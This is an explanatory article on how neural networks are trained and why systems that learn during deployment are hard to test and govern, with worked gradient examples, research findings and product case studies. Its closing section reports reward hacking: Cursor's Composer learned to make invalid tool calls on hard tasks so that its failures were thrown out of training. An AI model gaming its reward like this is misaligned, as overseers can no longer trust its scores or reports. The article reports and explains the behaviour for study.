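# Deep learning systems that learn from their interactions, and why they are hard to govern

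## How a trained system differs from a programmed one

To build software with deep learning, engineers create a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, rather than writing out what the program should do in each case. A computer then adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs fit a set of examples or score well with a grader. Chatbots, image classifiers and translation tools are all built this way.

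Deep learning systems can be awkward to regulate for two reasons, which people often confuse. First, every trained network behaves in ways that nobody wrote down, so nobody can look them up. Second, some products keep learning from their users after release, though many others keep the same parameters for as long as they are in use.

A junk-mail filter can be programmed or trained. A programmer might write a rule that moves a message to the junk folder if the sender is not in the address book and the message contains "wire transfer". If that rule misfiles a message from the bank, someone can find the line of code and change it. Training a filter starts with several thousand messages that people have marked as junk or not junk, and produces a list of numbers that the filter uses to sort them well. An engineer can print every number but won't find a line about wire transfers. To change how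 the filter treats messages from the bank, the engineer has to change the examples and train it again, or add a separate hand-written rule.

### Two points and one weight

A model's weights are its adjustable numbers. The smallest possible model has one weight, w, and computes y = wx. Suppose the training data are two points, where y should be 2 when x is 1, and 4 when x is 2.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, which engineers call the loss. Mean squared error is a common choice: take each prediction's error, square it, and average. Here that gives

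L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²] = 2.5(w − 2)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in repeated steps. Each step calculates the slope of the loss at the current weight, which here is 5(w − 2), and moves the weight downhill by the step size times that slope. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is w − 0.1 × 5(w − 2), so every step halves the remaining distance to 2.

| Step | w | Predictions at x = 1 and x = 2 | Loss | Slope |
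|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 and 2 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 and 3 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 and 3.5 | 0.156 | −1.25 |

The weight gradually approaches 2, so the model ends up doubling whatever it receives. Nobody wrote the rule "double it", but people did choose the two points, the squared error, the step size and the form y = wx, which allows only straight lines through the origin. A careless choice of step size can keep the weight from settling at 2. At 0.4, for example, the weight alternates between 0 and 4 forever.

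The same principle applies to a large language model, which has billions of weights or more. At each step, the computer uses a small batch of examples to find the slope for all the weights at once.

### Samuel's draughts program

Popular accounts define machine learning as giving computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". A video lesson from the training company DeepLearning.AI, *what is machine learning*, attributes the definition to Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, and it is usually dated to 1959. Koza (2004), in *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, gave the phrase as part of a question, in quotation marks, under the cautious label "Attributed to Arthur Samuel (1959)". The phrase is not in the paper Samuel published that year, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, though he may have used it elsewhere. In the paper, he wrote that programming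 computers to learn from experience should eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort".

Much of Samuel's draughts program was explicitly programmed. Samuel wrote in the rules of the game and a procedure for looking several moves ahead. The program judged the positions it reached by adding up terms, such as control of the centre or the number of squares a side could move to, each multiplied by a coefficient. People supplied the list of 38 terms, and the program learned which 16 to use at any one time, whether each should count for or against a position, and how heavily.

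The program learned by comparing, after a move, the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, the program gave more weight to the terms that had counted in the position's favour. In self-play, one copy, Alpha, adjusted its scoring during the game, while another, Beta, kept its scoring fixed. When Alpha won, its scoring replaced Beta's.

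Learning did not change one term, the piece advantage, which measures who has more men and kings on the board. Samuel fixed it by hand because it defined the task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play give-away better and better. A footnote gives a second reason. A program that only had to make its earlier and later scores agree could do so by counting the squares on the board, which never change, and would learn nothing about draughts.

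In the first seven games of the first test series, the program's play was "extremely poor". After 28 games it was approaching that of "a better-than-average player", although the program still could not win an endgame with two kings against one in a double corner. (The video lesson gives a figure of "maybe tens of thousands" of games of self-play, far more than the 1959 paper reports.) The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says this work created a false impression that draughts was a solved game. But Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* still described an improved version as "unable to outplay checker masters".

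In his 1959 paper, Samuel also described a neural-net approach, which starts with a randomly connected network and shapes it by reward and punishment. He thought this approach should lead to general-purpose learning machines but was a long way from practical use, and he chose the more efficient method of designing a program to learn only specific things. Modern deep learning uses the neural-net approach. Its designers specify much less than Samuel did, because the network forms its own terms from raw text or pixels instead of starting with a list like his 38.

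### How a language model gets its weights

Training a language model usually has two main stages, and use comes after them.

In pretraining, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "The capital of France is" is followed by "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. A probability of 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.11. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the model has to learn grammar, facts, arithmetic and some programming, though nobody set any of these as a separate goal. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer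 or with more questions of the same sort.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Engineers continue gradient descent on examples of good replies, then usually add reward-based training, which scores the model's own answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining but accounts for much of what a user notices, such as the model's tone, its refusals and its habit of answering the question.

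The weights normally stay fixed while the model is in use, and the model only computes outputs. It can still answer the same question differently each time, because the software around it usually picks each token partly at random. Developers decide separately whether a product also stores data from its users or learns from it.

### What the data leave open

The doubling model fits its two points perfectly, but so does the curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2), because the added term is zero when x is 1 or 2. At x = 3 the straight line gives 6 and the curve gives 8, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

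Training cannot choose between models that fit the training data equally well. Suppose the model has a second weight, c, so that it computes y = wx + c(x − 1)(x − 2). Training still moves w towards 2, as before. But changing c has no effect on the loss, because its term is zero at both training points. The slope for c is therefore zero, and c stays at its starting value. The prediction at x = 3 is 6 + 2c, so the trained model gives 6 if c starts at 0, 8 if it starts at 1, and 0 if it starts at −3. All three models have a perfect score, and more training or testing on the same two points cannot distinguish them, but a third data point at x = 3 would. Large networks start from random weights, so their equivalent of c is set at random.

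The standard treatment of this problem is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning test examples from the same source as the training data. One of their examples is close to the two-point case. Early in an epidemic, case counts reveal only the growth rate, which equals the transmission rate β minus 1/D, where D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. In their simulation, two such pairs fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting produced depended on the starting value of D.

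They then looked for the same thing in working deep learning systems. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. On ordinary test photographs the 50 models performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as much. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was only twice that on the ordinary photographs.

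Some of the other cases are closer to real harm. Ten versions of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random start, varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The team also used the language model BERT to make 100 versions of a tool that scores how similar two sentences are. All matched human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but they differed widely in how strongly they tied professions to gender. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

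A trained model can also go wrong for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model with the best possible score would have used it, and fixing the problem requires different data. In an underspecified case, a sound model may well be among those with equal scores, but the ordinary test cannot identify it, so developers have to test directly for the behaviour they need.

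It is less clear how far this carries over to today's language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the next-token predictions of models with different seeds differed at each stage of training. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. They agreed least on rare words and on words that carry content, such as nouns, as opposed to words like "the".

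Average scores hide most of this variation between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), retraining a model of 300 million weights with new seeds moved its loss by a standard deviation of only about 0.008. In the five-seed runs in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), on models with 50 million active weights, the standard deviation was 0.03 or less on nearly every collection of text, but it was 0.17 for one model on a set of yes-or-no questions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that small models trained with different seeds developed strikingly similar large-scale internal structure. Two runs of the same recipe therefore probably give models that are alike in most respects but differ on rare inputs and particular tasks, and ordinary tests are least likely to include those rare inputs. The models in these experiments are tiny by commercial standards, and few companies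 would pay to train their largest model five times to measure how much the results vary.

Samuel would have disagreed with part of this. He held that with a machine "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer (*Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Today in Science History). That fairly describes the draughts program, but it is only narrowly true of the model with two weights, because the starting value of c was put in but nobody intended anything by it.

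### What designers do and do not specify

Designers still choose a trained system's architecture, meaning the number of weights and how the network connects them. They also choose the objective, which is the loss or the reward, and the data, although no person reads more than a tiny fraction of its trillions of tokens. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also write long behavioural guidelines, covering which requests a model should refuse and whose instructions take priority.

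Staff, or other models, use these guidelines to write example replies and to grade answers, and training then shifts the weights towards outputs that earn good grades. No computer executes the guidelines clause by clause, as it would a program, so the company has to test the finished model to find out how reliably it follows them. Nobody chooses the value of any single weight, or the reply to any particular input outside the examples.

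Testers therefore have to measure both a system's capabilities, meaning what it can do when asked and given the means, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do in given conditions. For example, if a coding assistant can run commands on a user's computer, one successful deletion shows that it is capable of deleting a folder. Measuring its propensity to delete folders that nobody asked it to touch takes many trials under realistic conditions, and the result may change with the wording of the request. A failed capability test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the tester may have asked badly.

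The same assistant shows why it helps to distinguish the model from the system. The model is the trained network, which produces only text. The system is the model plus the software around it, including the interface, any memory, the settings, and, in this case, the tool that turns text into commands. The same weights can write a command to delete a folder with or without that tool, but they can destroy someone's work only if the tool is there to carry out the command. An engineer can add the tool, remove it, or make it require permission first, in ordinary code that anyone on the team can read.

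## Where a deployed system can store what it learns

An assistant can act on something a user told it last week only if the system stored that information. It might be stored in the text of an ongoing conversation, in a file or database outside the model, or in the model's weights.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort deployed systems into four kinds by where, if anywhere, they store what they learn from use. In a frozen system, nothing carries over from one request to the next. The other three kinds involve continual learning, which means any change in a deployed system's behaviour that comes from its experience in use, even if it lasts only ten minutes. In-context adaptation (CL1) keeps the change within the current session. Stored memory (CL2) keeps it in an external store that later sessions can read, and weight updating (CL3)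 keeps it in the model's numerical parameters. One product can combine several of these.

A system's output can be modeled as a random draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state. The state includes earlier messages, stored notes and the weights. The distribution assigns a probability to each output the system could produce. The state after turn t of session s is z_{s,t}, and an update rule computes the next state from the input, the output and any feedback. In a frozen system, z keeps its starting value, so the probabilities depend only on x.

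One can test for this by asking the system the same question many times before an experience and many times after it, because single answers vary by chance. If the probabilities of its answers differ, z has changed, and the point at which the difference disappears is a clue to where the change was. Suppose a model's training has led it to answer "30 days" when asked when invoices are due. On Monday a user corrects it, saying that at this company the answer is 45.

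| Kind of system | Later in Monday's session | Tuesday, same user | Tuesday, another user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| In-context adaptation | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Stored memory | 45 days | 45 days | 30 days, unless the two share a store |
| Weight updating | 30 days until the next update | 45 days, if the update worked | 45 days, if the two share weights |

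### Sessions and outside stores

Anyone can download the weights of Qwen3.5, a family of language models, and write a script that has one of them translate sentences one at a time. If the script includes nothing from earlier requests in each new one, the system is exactly the same for the ten-thousandth sentence as for the first.

A conversation in ChatGPT also leaves the weights unchanged, but the software keeps a transcript, adds each new message to it, and gives the model the whole transcript at every turn. The model predicts the next tokens from that text, including Monday's correction about invoices. A new chat starts with a new transcript, which doesn't contain the correction. Long transcripts eventually outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) notes that Anthropic's Claude gets around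 this limit by writing summaries for itself during long sessions. Models can also get worse within a session. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which long conversations reduced models' accuracy and weakened their refusals.

With stored memory, the model or a separate program picks out something worth keeping, during or after a session, and writes it to a file or database. When a later session begins, or when a question seems related, the software fetches the note and places it in the context, where the model reads it like any other text. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes how ChatGPT remembers details about its users and what they look up, and how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses an "auto memory" to take notes on users' preferences and feedback. Other companies sell memory as a separate product. Weaviate, for example,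 offers a memory service, built on its database, that extracts notes from conversations and resolves inconsistencies between them over time.

A short note can change a system's behaviour a lot. If a coding assistant saves the line "the user is happy for me to delete old folders", it may delete folders without asking in every later session, even though it asked for permission the week before and its weights haven't changed. But an operator can find the line in the store and delete it, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) treats this as the main practical difference between memory and weight updating.

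### Learning that reaches the weights

A weight-updating system records what happens in use and turns some of it into a training signal, such as a user's correction or a click. A training program then continues gradient descent from the current checkpoint (the latest saved version of the weights), and the new checkpoint goes into service, ideally after a test. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day, according to Wilf-Townsend. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a narrower product, a feature from MVTec Software for adapting factory vision models to changing production conditions.

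Many older commercial systems routinely update their weights. A video service may record which recommendations people clicked on, retrain its ranking model overnight and serve the new weights in the morning. The weights don't change during the day, but this still counts as weight updating because the retraining is automatic and its effects last. Viewers share one model, so each person's clicks slightly alter what others see.

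A bank's fraud model can learn in the same way from payments that customers later dispute. But once the model blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the payment was legitimate, so the model's own decisions limit what it can learn from.

### Cases near the boundaries

An assistant might answer staff questions by searching the company's documents and placing the best passages in the context, a method called retrieval. Its answers change as documents are added each week. Pacchiardi and colleagues list retrieval under stored memory but treat an index that grows over time as partly parameter-based. This is a little confusing, because adding a document to an index need not change any weight.

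It seems clearer to ask where each new entry came from. When staff upload a revised handbook, they change the system, but it has not learned anything from use. If the assistant saves its own resolved cases and retrieves them later, that is stored memory. If engineers retrain the network that ranks the passages on records of which passages people opened, that is weight updating. A single product may do all three.

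A chatbot whose next release is trained on old chats is harder to classify. The company collects feedback, trains a new version on it, evaluates that version and then releases it, so something a user typed in March may affect the weights that other people use in September. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from continual learning, along with one-off retraining that a user starts, because neither is continuous or autonomous. This makes sense for testing, since the company can examine the September version before anyone relies on it. The exclusion becomes less convincing as releases become more frequent, because no natural line separates two releases a year from several a day. The case for it then depends on whether anyone tests each version before users get it.

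Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of a chatbot corrupted by its users, but it is weaker evidence of learning from users than its reputation suggests. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and other offensive messages. For some of these, a user had written "repeat after me" followed by a sentence, and Tay posted the sentence. In the notation above, the offensive words were already in x, so a frozen system with the same feature would also have posted them.

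Other offensive replies were not direct repetitions, so Tay may well have kept something from earlier exchanges. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not publicly explain how Tay stored what it learned. To show that users had changed Tay itself, someone would have needed to ask it neutral questions from new accounts early and late on the same day and compare the answers. The incident is a good warning against letting strangers dictate a company's public posts, but it does not establish that anyone's messages changed the weights.

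### One weight, two tasks

Updating a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as learning new tasks at the expense of proficiency on old ones. The other kinds of learning mostly avoid this problem.

Even a model with one weight, y = wx, can forget a task it has learned. Suppose task A is to double the input, so the best weight is w = 2, and the best weight for task B is w = −1. Let the losses be (w − 2)² for A and (w + 1)² for B. Training on A brings w to 2. If training then continues on B alone, w falls to −1 and the loss on A rises from 0 to 9, because B's loss contains no term for A that would keep w near 2.

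An obvious repair is to add a penalty for leaving A's value. With equal strength for both terms, the training loss becomes

L(w) = (w + 1)² + (w − 2)²

Its slope is 4w − 2, which is zero at w = 0.5. Given an input of 1, the model returns 0.5, but the correct output is 2 for task A and −1 for task B. The loss is 2.25 on each task, and the model is no use for either. Changing the strength of the penalty only lowers the loss on one task by raising it on the other. If the penalty counts λ times as much as B's loss, the best weight is (2λ − 1)/(λ + 1). This gives 1.5 when λ is 5 and approaches 2 as λ grows, while the loss on B steadily increases.

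Large networks avoid part of this trade-off because they have spare weights. In the two-weight model y = wx + c(x − 1)(x − 2), for example, changing c doesn't affect the predictions at x = 1 and x = 2, the two points of task A. Suppose task B is a single new example, where y should be −3 when x is 3. The prediction there is 3w + 2c, so w = 2 and c = −4.5 fit all three points exactly.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find that solution, because both weights affect the prediction at x = 3 and so it changes both. Starting from w = 2 and c = 0, training on B alone ends at about w = −0.08 and c = −1.38, so the model forgets A even though it could have fit both tasks.

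Spare weights help here only because the tasks use different inputs. If one task requires an output of 2 and the other requires −1 for the same input, no number of weights can satisfy both. Language models can often avoid this conflict because the surrounding text indicates which task they are doing. Sometimes the old answer should be forgotten, as when a company changes its refund policy and wants its assistant to stop giving the previous one.

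*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng et al., 2026) derives a formula for how learning one token changes a model's prediction of another. In a real network, harmful interference can be a concentrated collision, as in the one-weight example, or an erosion that accumulates over many updates. The paper also reports that over longer periods, the updates reshape the network so that later training signals have less effect.

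### Ways to forget less

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes the penalty depend on how much each weight matters to the old task. The loss during training on task B is

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here θ stands for all the weights, L_B is the loss on the new task, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how sensitive the model's outputs on task A are to weight i. In the two-weight example, under the usual assumptions for squared error, F is 2.5 for w (the average of x²) and zero for c. The penalty therefore discourages changes to w but not to c, so training settles at w = 2 and c = −4.5, the solution that plain gradient descent did not find.

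In real cases, a task may depend on particular combinations of weights, but the formula scores each weight separately. It also measures sensitivity at the old weights, so it becomes less reliable as the model moves away from them.

Replay is simpler. The trainer keeps some old examples and mixes them with the new ones, so that the loss still includes the old task. Training on all three points in the example also finds w = 2 and c = −4.5. But someone has to keep the old data, which may be private, very large or, for a model downloaded from another company, unavailable. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) describes a way to shrink the archive to a few examples that preserve the training signal of everything seen so far, and to update them as data arrive. On average across five text-classification datasets, the method beat every other method tested,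 but classifying text is a much narrower task than the work of a general assistant.

Engineers can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added set. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A, which form an adapter. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-8 adapter adds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, unless someone has merged it into the original weights.

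*Learning through Discernment* (2026) summarises research which found that such adapters learn less than full retraining but also forget less. They still disturb the model. *Delta N-gram* (2026) builds on a comparison in which researchers wrote new information into a 48-layer model in several ways and measured how far its internal representations of general inputs drifted. Two uses of LoRA produced drift of 64% to 97% on mathematics and 35% to 39% on code. Changing only a lookup table indexed by short runs of tokens produced drift of 26% on mathematics and 15% on code, and the drift did not grow as tasks accumulated.

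### Why language models rarely update themselves in use

Forgetting is one reason not to store everything a system learns in its weights, and the remedies only reduce it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested language models that learn facts from a stream of claims, and found that updates lowered retention of facts they had not touched by 3 to 4 percentage points. The paper recommends using retrieval for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed, and reserving the weights for stable facts in constant use. With retrieval, someone still has to decide which sources to trust, because false documents in the store also mislead a model.

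A model may also be unable to use a fact that has been written into its weights. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model recalled 80% of 100 facts when they were in the prompt, but only 30% when they had instead been trained into its weights. In another test, the researchers updated the model's weights on a whole long document and then showed it only the last 2,000 tokens. It scored within two points of a frozen model that saw the same 2,000 tokens. Other training methods may well do better, but for a product team adding a fact, the prompt is cheaper and, on this evidence, more dependable.

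A provider normally runs one set of weights for many customers, so a bad lesson learned from one can affect all the others. Keeping a separate copy for each customer would avoid this, but the copies cost money to store and run. The model's safety training is also stored in the weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a network that can forget old skills could also lose its training to refuse harmful requests.

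The 2026 Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of continual learning. It reports that products are already beginning to use memory and revised instructions, often with a person approving each change. Routine weight updates are further off because businesses first want good answers about privacy, poisoned data, audits and how to undo a change.

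### Two attempts to change the design

Some researchers think the problem starts with the architecture. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Most current language models are transformers, which combine attention, which draws on the current text, with feed-forward blocks, which store much of what the model learned in training. In their analysis, attention updates with every token, the feed-forward blocks never update after training, and no part updates at a rate in between.

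Their design, Hope, fills that gap with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Over a text of 8,192 tokens, a block that updates every 512 tokens would change 16 times, and one that updates every 4,096 tokens would change twice. Fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they have learned, while slow blocks keep it longer, so the model can partly recover what a fast block has lost. A smaller module before the chain generates its own training targets and learning rates as it reads. Engineers can start the blocks from a pretrained model's weights instead of training everything from scratch.

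They tested Hope on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about an unfamiliar collection of texts. On three text-classification datasets in which new categories arrived in stages, it was more accurate than the methods they compared it with, including in-context learning. These controlled benchmarks have clear right answers, whereas a deployed system would learn from users who contradict each other and sometimes lie. Hope also does not quite fit the taxonomy, because if the software resets the fast blocks when a session ends, the change is in the weights but lasts no longer than a transcript.

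In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, in which they let a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model edit itself without gradient descent. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write Python code to read and change its weights, inspect its internal activations, and compare edited and unedited versions on the same problems. It had up to 20 test runs and 200 code runs.

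In the main experiment, the software checked the edit on problems the session could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The researchers tested the submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with the model answering each problem eight times. The original model got 57.2% right, and the three edited versions got 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. Only the first gain was within the range of chance.

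The best edit raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. Many of the original model's failures were answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, often repeating one sentence. The edit cut the share of unfinished answers from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose. So the model seems mainly to have become better at finishing its answers, and there is little sign that it learned new mathematics.

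The steady rise over the eight sessions also means less than it seems to, because the last session did not build on the earlier ones. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The check before submission did not identify the best edit either. It showed a gain of 6.6 points for session 2 and 2.5 for session 8, but session 8's edit did better on the unseen problems, so an operator who kept the edit with the highest gain on the check would have kept the wrong one.

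The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to luck. Fan and colleagues made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's score on 200 unseen problems from 58.5% to zero. They told the intact model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which raised the copy's score to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix's values would have raised it to 55.0%.

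Smaller models in the same family did badly with the same tools. The 2-billion-parameter model never made an edit. The 4-billion model's edits broke it in every test, and it eventually withdrew them, while the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. All of this was in a research setting, on problems the researchers supplied, so it is not yet learning from users. But a deployed system with write access to its weights would not need a training pipeline to change them, which removes one practical barrier. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every edited model before anyone uses it.

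### Products in December 2026

In December 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use the way a brain does. That is very probably still true a year later. In 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues described memory features as widely used and weight changes after release as a research topic. Fan and colleagues still assumed in November that a language model is "trained once and frozen". The personalisation that Hornstein describes in ChatGPT and Claude Code consists of memories and notes.

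The start-up Engram, which is separate from Weaviate's memory service of the same name, comes closer than most. Engram (2026) announced its launch on June 23 with $98 million in funding and Microsoft, Notion and Harvey as early partners. It trains existing pretrained models on a customer's own material. Its founders said on an investor's podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, that they aim to get new knowledge deep into the weights. One of them, Jessy Lin, expected this to work alongside prompts and tools.

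Engram's published results so far concern a more limited kind of learning. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram gave a model a fixed set of notes about a workspace and used reward-based training to improve how it used them. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat leading models that had the same notes. However, this was a separate round of training, and the weights did not change as people worked. The post also describes text memory as the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's work on Microsoft 365 was still a pilot in late August.

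Companies do not have to announce every change to a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that outsiders have little information about how often the large laboratories update the models behind their products. A user who asks the same question twice and gets different answers usually cannot tell whether the cause was chance, a saved note or new weights.

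## How users' responses change a model's weights

Cursor has given an unusually detailed account of training a coding model on its users' reactions. The model, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop that can release new weights about every five hours, which makes Composer a clear case of weight updating. (RL is reinforcement learning, another name for reward-based training.)

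### From a reaction to a new checkpoint

Suppose a programmer asks Composer to fix a bug, and it changes three files. The programmer may keep the changes, undo them, or write back that the login page no longer works. The Cursor app logs the reaction, usually within an hour, and the company's data pipeline converts the log into a reward. Jackson and colleagues do not publish the formula, but they say that part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes.

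In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from these interactions. A training program then calculates how to adjust all the weights, and engineers run tests on the new checkpoint. One of these is CursorBench, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If the tests show no significant regression, the company releases the checkpoint and starts collecting reactions to it.

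张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of a podcast discussion, that Charlie O'Neill of the training company Baseten described a stricter rule, under which Cursor discards any checkpoint that does not improve on the benchmark. The difference matters because five-hour cycles allow almost five releases a day. If each release lost a tenth of a point, too little to count as significant, and the tests compared it only with the previous one, the model would lose more than three points in a week.

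Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, which work well because a computer is easy to simulate. The people giving the instructions are much harder to simulate, and training on live interactions removes the need to simulate them. The company ran A/B tests, giving different groups of users different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users spent waiting fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the two smaller figures are.

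### The policy-gradient update

A user who undoes an edit has told the company that the edit was bad, but not what a good one would have looked like. Pretraining doesn't have this problem, because the text always supplies the correct next token. Policy-gradient methods can learn from the score alone. In their basic form, the update is

θ_new = θ + η · (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here θ stands for the weights, η is the step size, and N is the number of logged responses. The policy, π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), is the probability that the model gives response yᵢ to request xᵢ. The advantage, Aᵢ, is the response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. The gradient, ∇ log π_θ, is the direction in which moving the weights makes that response more likely.

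For each response, the training program computes a change to the weights that would make the response more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below. It scales each change in proportion to the difference between the score and the baseline, then applies the average of these changes.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and can answer a request in only two ways. It gives the first answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average update to θ is η · p(1 − p) · (r₁ − r₂), where η is the step size and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers. If θ starts at 0, p is 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.25 and p to about 0.56. The next batch of responses will contain more of the first answer, and the next update will increase θ again.

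In its simulated training, Cursor has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. A live user normally sees only one attempt, so the baseline for judging it has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from other users' requests.

The formula averages over the current model's responses, so the logs should come from that model, and engineers call such data on-policy. Suppose last week's checkpoint put long comments in half its code, users disliked them, and this week's checkpoint does so only 5% of the time. Training on last week's logs would discourage long comments as strongly as if half the code still had them, and might produce a model that never writes any. Engineers can correct for this by multiplying each response's contribution by its current probability divided by its old one. But a response that has gone from 1% to 20% then counts twenty times as much as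 one whose probability hasn't changed, and a few such responses can dominate a batch.

Jackson and colleagues say the five-hour cycle keeps their data on-policy or almost on-policy. The signal is still noisy, so training needs large batches. They expect that using older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Policy-gradient updates seem better suited to changing a model's habits than to adding knowledge. O'Neill said that hundreds of small updates by other methods, such as training on example answers, cause catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so the model forgets less but also learns little new information.

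### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to score well without doing what Cursor wanted, a problem known as reward hacking. In one case, Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, the type of command Composer uses to read files or run programs. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded failures could not lower its reward.

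To illustrate the incentive, suppose a task has a 30% chance of success, and an honest attempt scores +1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Its average score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. A discarded example adds nothing to the sum in the update, so it effectively scores 0.

| Rule for broken calls | Average for an honest attempt | Score for a broken call | Behaviour that becomes more common |
|---|---|---|---|
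| Discard the example | −0.4 | 0 | Broken calls |
| Count it as −1 | −0.4 | −1 | Honest attempts |

With a success rate of s, an honest attempt scores 2s − 1 on average, which is negative when s is below 50%. Under the old rule, breaking the call therefore scored better only on the harder tasks. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If they count as −1, an honest attempt scores better on any task with some chance of success.

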